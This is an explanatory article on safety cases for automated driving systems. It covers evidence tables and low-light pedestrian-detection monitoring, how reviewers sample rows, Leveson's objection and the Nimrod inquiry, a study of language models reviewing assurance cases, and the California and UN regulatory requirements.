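When the SPI crosses its threshold, the row no longer supports its parent claim, and neither does any other evidence that relies on the same lighting assumption, though the claim may still be true. The developer has to mark the row as unsupported and follow its links up the tree. In this example, the claims about braking for pedestrians at night and about night service lose their support, but the claims about daytime driving are unaffected. A parent claim with an alternative branch, such as a LIDAR that can trigger the brakes by itself, may still be supported if that branch has its own evidence that it works in the dark.

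The developer can restore the support by getting the city to repair the lamps, keeping the fleet off the dark streets, or having testers measure detection at 4 lux and write a new row. Raising the threshold is legitimate only if new evidence justifies it.

An onboard alarm has a smaller effect. When the car slows to 27 km/h, it moves from the conditions of one row to those of another, which covers dark crossings at low speed. That row needs its own evidence, as Cruise's pullover after a collision did.

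Chance can also push an SPI over its threshold. In 500 night encounters, a true share of 2% would produce 10 dark crossings on average, but there is about a 13% chance of 14 or more. People who want to keep the cars running will point this out, so the developer should state in the planned response that the cars stay off the affected streets during the investigation.

### Why a monitor needs its own row

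The low-light monitor supports the claim only if it misses no more than 18% of dark crossings. Like the blockage detector for dirty lenses, it needs its own claim and test:

| Claim | Evidence type | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor misses at most 18% of crossings below 20 lux | Night tests with lamps switched off, compared with a light meter | Test crossings have backgrounds like those in service; the camera window is clean; exposure data arrive on time |

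By the formula for clean trials, only 16 dark crossings without a missed alarm are needed to support this at 95% confidence, but they must be independent and representative. Sixteen crossings without a shop window, for example, would not have revealed the missed alarm above.

A monitor can also have the same weakness as the part it is meant to check. Aslam and colleagues implemented two monitors and tested them in vehicles. One compares the outputs of several perception models, using thresholds from a hazard analysis, and excludes any model that deviates too far from the others. When the other detects an object unlike those in the training data, the car switches to a simpler program that groups LIDAR points by shape and treats cylinders as pedestrians. If neither path is good enough, the car can make an emergency stop, and remote staff can step in.

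Both monitors could fail at a dark crossing if all the models relied mainly on the camera. The models would all classify the road as empty, so the first monitor would find no conflict and the second would have no strange object to detect. The LIDAR program might well detect the pedestrian, but nothing would trigger the switch to it. A separate light check would cover this gap, provided that a dirty lens or a frozen image didn't disable it too.

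The monitor's row has its own assumptions, and monitoring each of those would add more rows. The chain can end with something a person can check directly, such as a monthly visit to 20 random crossings with a light meter.

### How to review the table

A large safety case is hard to review. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions one for an air traffic control system that may exceed 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers often have to piece together the argument from such material before they can judge it, a task the field calls "industrial archaeology". Tired reviewers then tend to check the presentation instead of the reasoning.

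The GSN standard recommends reviewing an argument in four stages, in order of difficulty. The reviewer identifies the argument, checks its structure for faults such as circular reasoning, checks that it is complete and unambiguous, and finally tries to defeat it. An evidence table makes the first two stages fairly quick, which leaves more time to examine the results and assumptions.

Most reviewers can't check every row in depth, so they have to sample. Suppose 40 of a table's 400 rows are faulty. A random sample of 30 rows has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. But if only one row is faulty, the chance of picking it is 7.5%. Reviewers should therefore add to the random sample rows that many claims depend on, rows for fallbacks, and rows that changed since the last review. The reviewer, rather than the developer, should choose the sample.

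For each row in the sample, the reviewer opens the underlying results, because a summary can leave out problems. The mismatch between SMIRK's limits of 1% and 3%, for example, shows up only in the full tables. The reviewer should recalculate at least one figure from the raw data and look at the worst results as well as the average. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026), a paper on ADS safety cases, distinguishes between whether the developer has specified a process to support a claim and whether anyone has carried that process out, and a test plan shows only that the process has been specified.

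The next job is to compare the test with the service. For the claim that the camera detects a pedestrian from 20 metres at 20 lux or more, a reviewer might find the following (invented) differences:

| Condition | In the test | In service |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps | White LED | White LED and orange sodium |
| Camera window | New | Up to three years old |
| Software | Release 4.2 | Release 4.3 |
| Pedestrian | Dummy in ordinary clothes | Also people in reflective strips |
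| Car's speed | 40 km/h | Up to 50 km/h on two streets |

Some of these differences may not matter, but the developer has to explain why. The speed does matter, because with the same delay and braking, a car at 50 km/h needs 20.7 metres to stop, so detection from 20 metres is no longer enough.

Missing assumptions are harder to find because the reviewer has no entry to check. The methods for finding assumptions about light and sensors work here too, especially asking someone outside the project. The reviewer can also read the incident log and look for the row that should have covered each event. If there is no such row, an assumption was probably never written down.

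Finally, the reviewer tries to refute the claim. It helps to write down beforehand what result would count as a refutation, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. In this case, the reviewer might request ten runs with a dummy in reflective strips under an orange lamp, and agree with the developer that a claim about *every* pedestrian is refuted if the system first detects the dummy from less than 20 metres in any run. A claim about 99% of pedestrians would need a larger test. The reviewer then records whether the row supports the claim as written, supports only a narrower one, or doesn't support it at all.

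### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that reviews like this can make up for a flaw in the safety-case approach itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and usually find some. Leveson wants engineers to spend that effort on finding out how the system could be unsafe.

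An evidence table is open to the same objection. It has a column for evidence that supports the claim but none for evidence against it. A developer who runs five tests and passes three could enter only those three, perhaps honestly believing that the other two had been set up badly.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, most likely because escaped fuel reached a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway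 because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork.

Those 30 years of field data had the usual weakness that engineers had modified the aircraft during that time. The in-flight refuelling equipment was one of the changes that contributed to the danger. If a row had listed the assumption "the aircraft is the same as the one that built up this record", that assumption would have been false. But a team that had already made up its mind might not have written that row, which is Leveson's point.

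Defenders of safety cases reply that Haddon-Cave wanted to improve them rather than abolish them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. But his report also gives critics some support, because he warned that GSN and similar methods could lead people to assume the conclusion and then look for evidence to support it.

Another reply is that the method itself can require engineers to look for problems. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, for example, requires developers to look for defeaters. GSN now has a dialectic extension, which lets an author attach a challenge to any part of an argument and mark that part as defeated. However, these features only provide a place to record objections, and somebody with a reason to object still has to raise them. The Warwick and Wayve researchers list confirmation bias as a remaining limitation of Assurance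 2.0.

Defenders of safety cases can also point out that bias affects the alternatives. An engineer who believes a system is safe can overlook a hazard in a hazard analysis as easily as in a safety case, and a written argument at least gives an outsider something specific to challenge. This is a good reply if an outsider reads the argument, but a much weaker one if the only readers work for the developer and have a launch date to meet.

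Leveson's objection seems right about how people behave but less convincing as a reason to give up safety cases. Two easy changes to the table would reduce the problem. Adding a "result that would refute this claim" column forces the author to think about failure before the test. Requiring an entry for every planned test, whether or not the system passes, makes it harder to leave out bad results. Even with both changes, the table still needs a reviewer who gains nothing from a favourable answer.

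### Language models as reviewers

Language models don't get tired, so they might help reviewers search through long safety case documents. Yu and colleagues tested this with four models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model reviewed four published assurance cases from cars, medical devices and computing against each of the GSN standard's four review stages. The cases were in GSN and had been converted to text.

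They tried three kinds of prompt. The simplest only described the task, another added step-by-step instructions, and the third also included an example of a finished review. Four cases, four stages, four models, three prompts and five repetitions produced 960 reviews. One assessor rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was, following guidelines that two assessors had agreed on.

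| Model | Simple prompt | With steps | With steps and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |

The prompt made more difference than the model. The averages also don't show how much the three ratings differed. DeepSeek-R1's best reviews were rated better for being informative (about 1.2) than for being useful (2.7). They explained problems clearly, but the problems were often not worth a developer's time. For example, the models tended to object to documents that an assurance case mentioned but that nobody had given them.

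The four models did better with structural faults. The safety case for a medical infusion pump contained five duplicate labels, and GPT-4.1 found all of them in one review. But one of the duplicates led Gemini to report wrongly that a claim had no evidence. All four models sometimes missed claims that did lack support.

The models also scored the assurance cases themselves. Their average scores were mostly close to 3 out of 5, but the models agreed with each other only about as much as expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A developer would therefore have learned very little by asking a second model to confirm the first one's score.

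The study's main limitation is that nobody had a list of all the faults in the four cases. It therefore measures how good the reviews seemed to one expert, not how many faults they missed, which matters more for safety. Current models are far more capable than the four tested and may well do better, but they also need a better test. A developer could copy its table, delete 20 assumptions or change 20 version numbers, and count how many of the changes a model or human reviewer finds.

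For now, a model seems most useful for comparing ranges, labels and software versions across hundreds of rows. To compare tested and deployed conditions, it also needs the test reports and the fleet's records from the developer.

### What California requires

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers must test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to deploy commercially. Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Manufacturers must also prepare a structured safety case for the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

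Confidence that the vehicle is safe has to come mostly from the safety case rather than from miles driven. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious crash shows only that such crashes happen no more than 60 times per million miles. That limit is nearly 300 times the human rate of 0.21 per million miles.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a manufacturer must submit a comprehensive description of the safety case, including how the evidence supports it. The department decided against asking for all the supporting evidence because this "may be highly technical and voluminous". It also prescribes no single standard because it recognises that none covers all of ADS safety. Manufacturers must explain which standards, methods and best practices they used.

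An evidence table would be a convenient way to write such a description, but the department doesn't mention one in its explanation. With only a description, a reviewer at the department can question the reasoning and look for missing assumptions, but can't recalculate a result. The department can partly make up for this by requesting specific information about incidents on public roads.

The department also removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case, because manufacturers have to keep refining the document throughout the system's life. It used to require manufacturers to report every time the automated system was switched off during a test, including routine and precautionary cases. It now requires them to report takeovers by test drivers after a malfunction or a loss of performance, along with hard braking and immobilised vehicles. These figures could serve as SPIs,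 but they might not include a precautionary takeover at a dark crossing, so the developer should keep its own count of such takeovers.

### What the UN rules require

The UN forum adopted two sets of rules with different legal status in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 covers countries that approve vehicles before sale under a 1958 agreement. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still describes it as a draft. It will count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than a fifth of the agreement's parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

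The global technical regulation comes under a separate 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. It doesn't become national law automatically. Each country is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of it, and a country that decides it can't must explain why in writing, as NHTSA noted before the vote. China's delegate told a UN session in January 2026 that China's national rules build on the draft and add more detailed provisions.

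Both sets of rules require a safety management system, a safety case, monitoring after deployment, and virtual, track and real-world tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft treated a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Authorities could also request demonstrations, audits or more tests.

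Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes several paragraphs of No. 185 that bear directly on claims and evidence:

| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 7.3.2.14 | The manufacturer describes how it selected scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations |
| 7.3.2.16(a) | The safety case includes test plans with the "methodology, metrics, and targets" for reasonable coverage of the ODD |
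| 8.3.1.4(g) | The test evidence covers foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the ODD's boundaries |
| 8.3.2.1.2 | Results from all three kinds of test are together "sufficient to support the ADS safety case claims" |
| 8.3.2.4.1.5 | Assessors check whether the tests are suitable evidence, especially their "coverage, consistency, and relevance" |

None of these passages requires a table, and none mentions assumptions. But a manufacturer would struggle to show that its tests are relevant without comparing the test conditions with those in service, which is the purpose of the assumptions column. The paragraph on boundaries would also apply to the low-light example. If the ODD includes crossings at 20 lux, tests at 60 lux would not be enough, and the manufacturer would also have to consider what happens at 15 lux.

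Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, says that under the regulation, "miles driven is not evidence". That claim goes further than the paragraphs the company quotes. Real-world testing is one of the three kinds of test, so miles can be evidence if the manufacturer shows which conditions they covered, something a large total alone wouldn't do.

A separate guidance document is meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules without adding obligations. One proposal for it, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would add references on SPIs, including several industry documents on measuring how well an ADS drives. Another, from the European Commission, concerns the confirmatory tests that assessors use to check a manufacturer's results. Assessors could consider the safety case's claims when choosing the scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). An assessor who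 read the low-light row could then ask for a test at 20 lux with a bright shop window behind the pedestrian.
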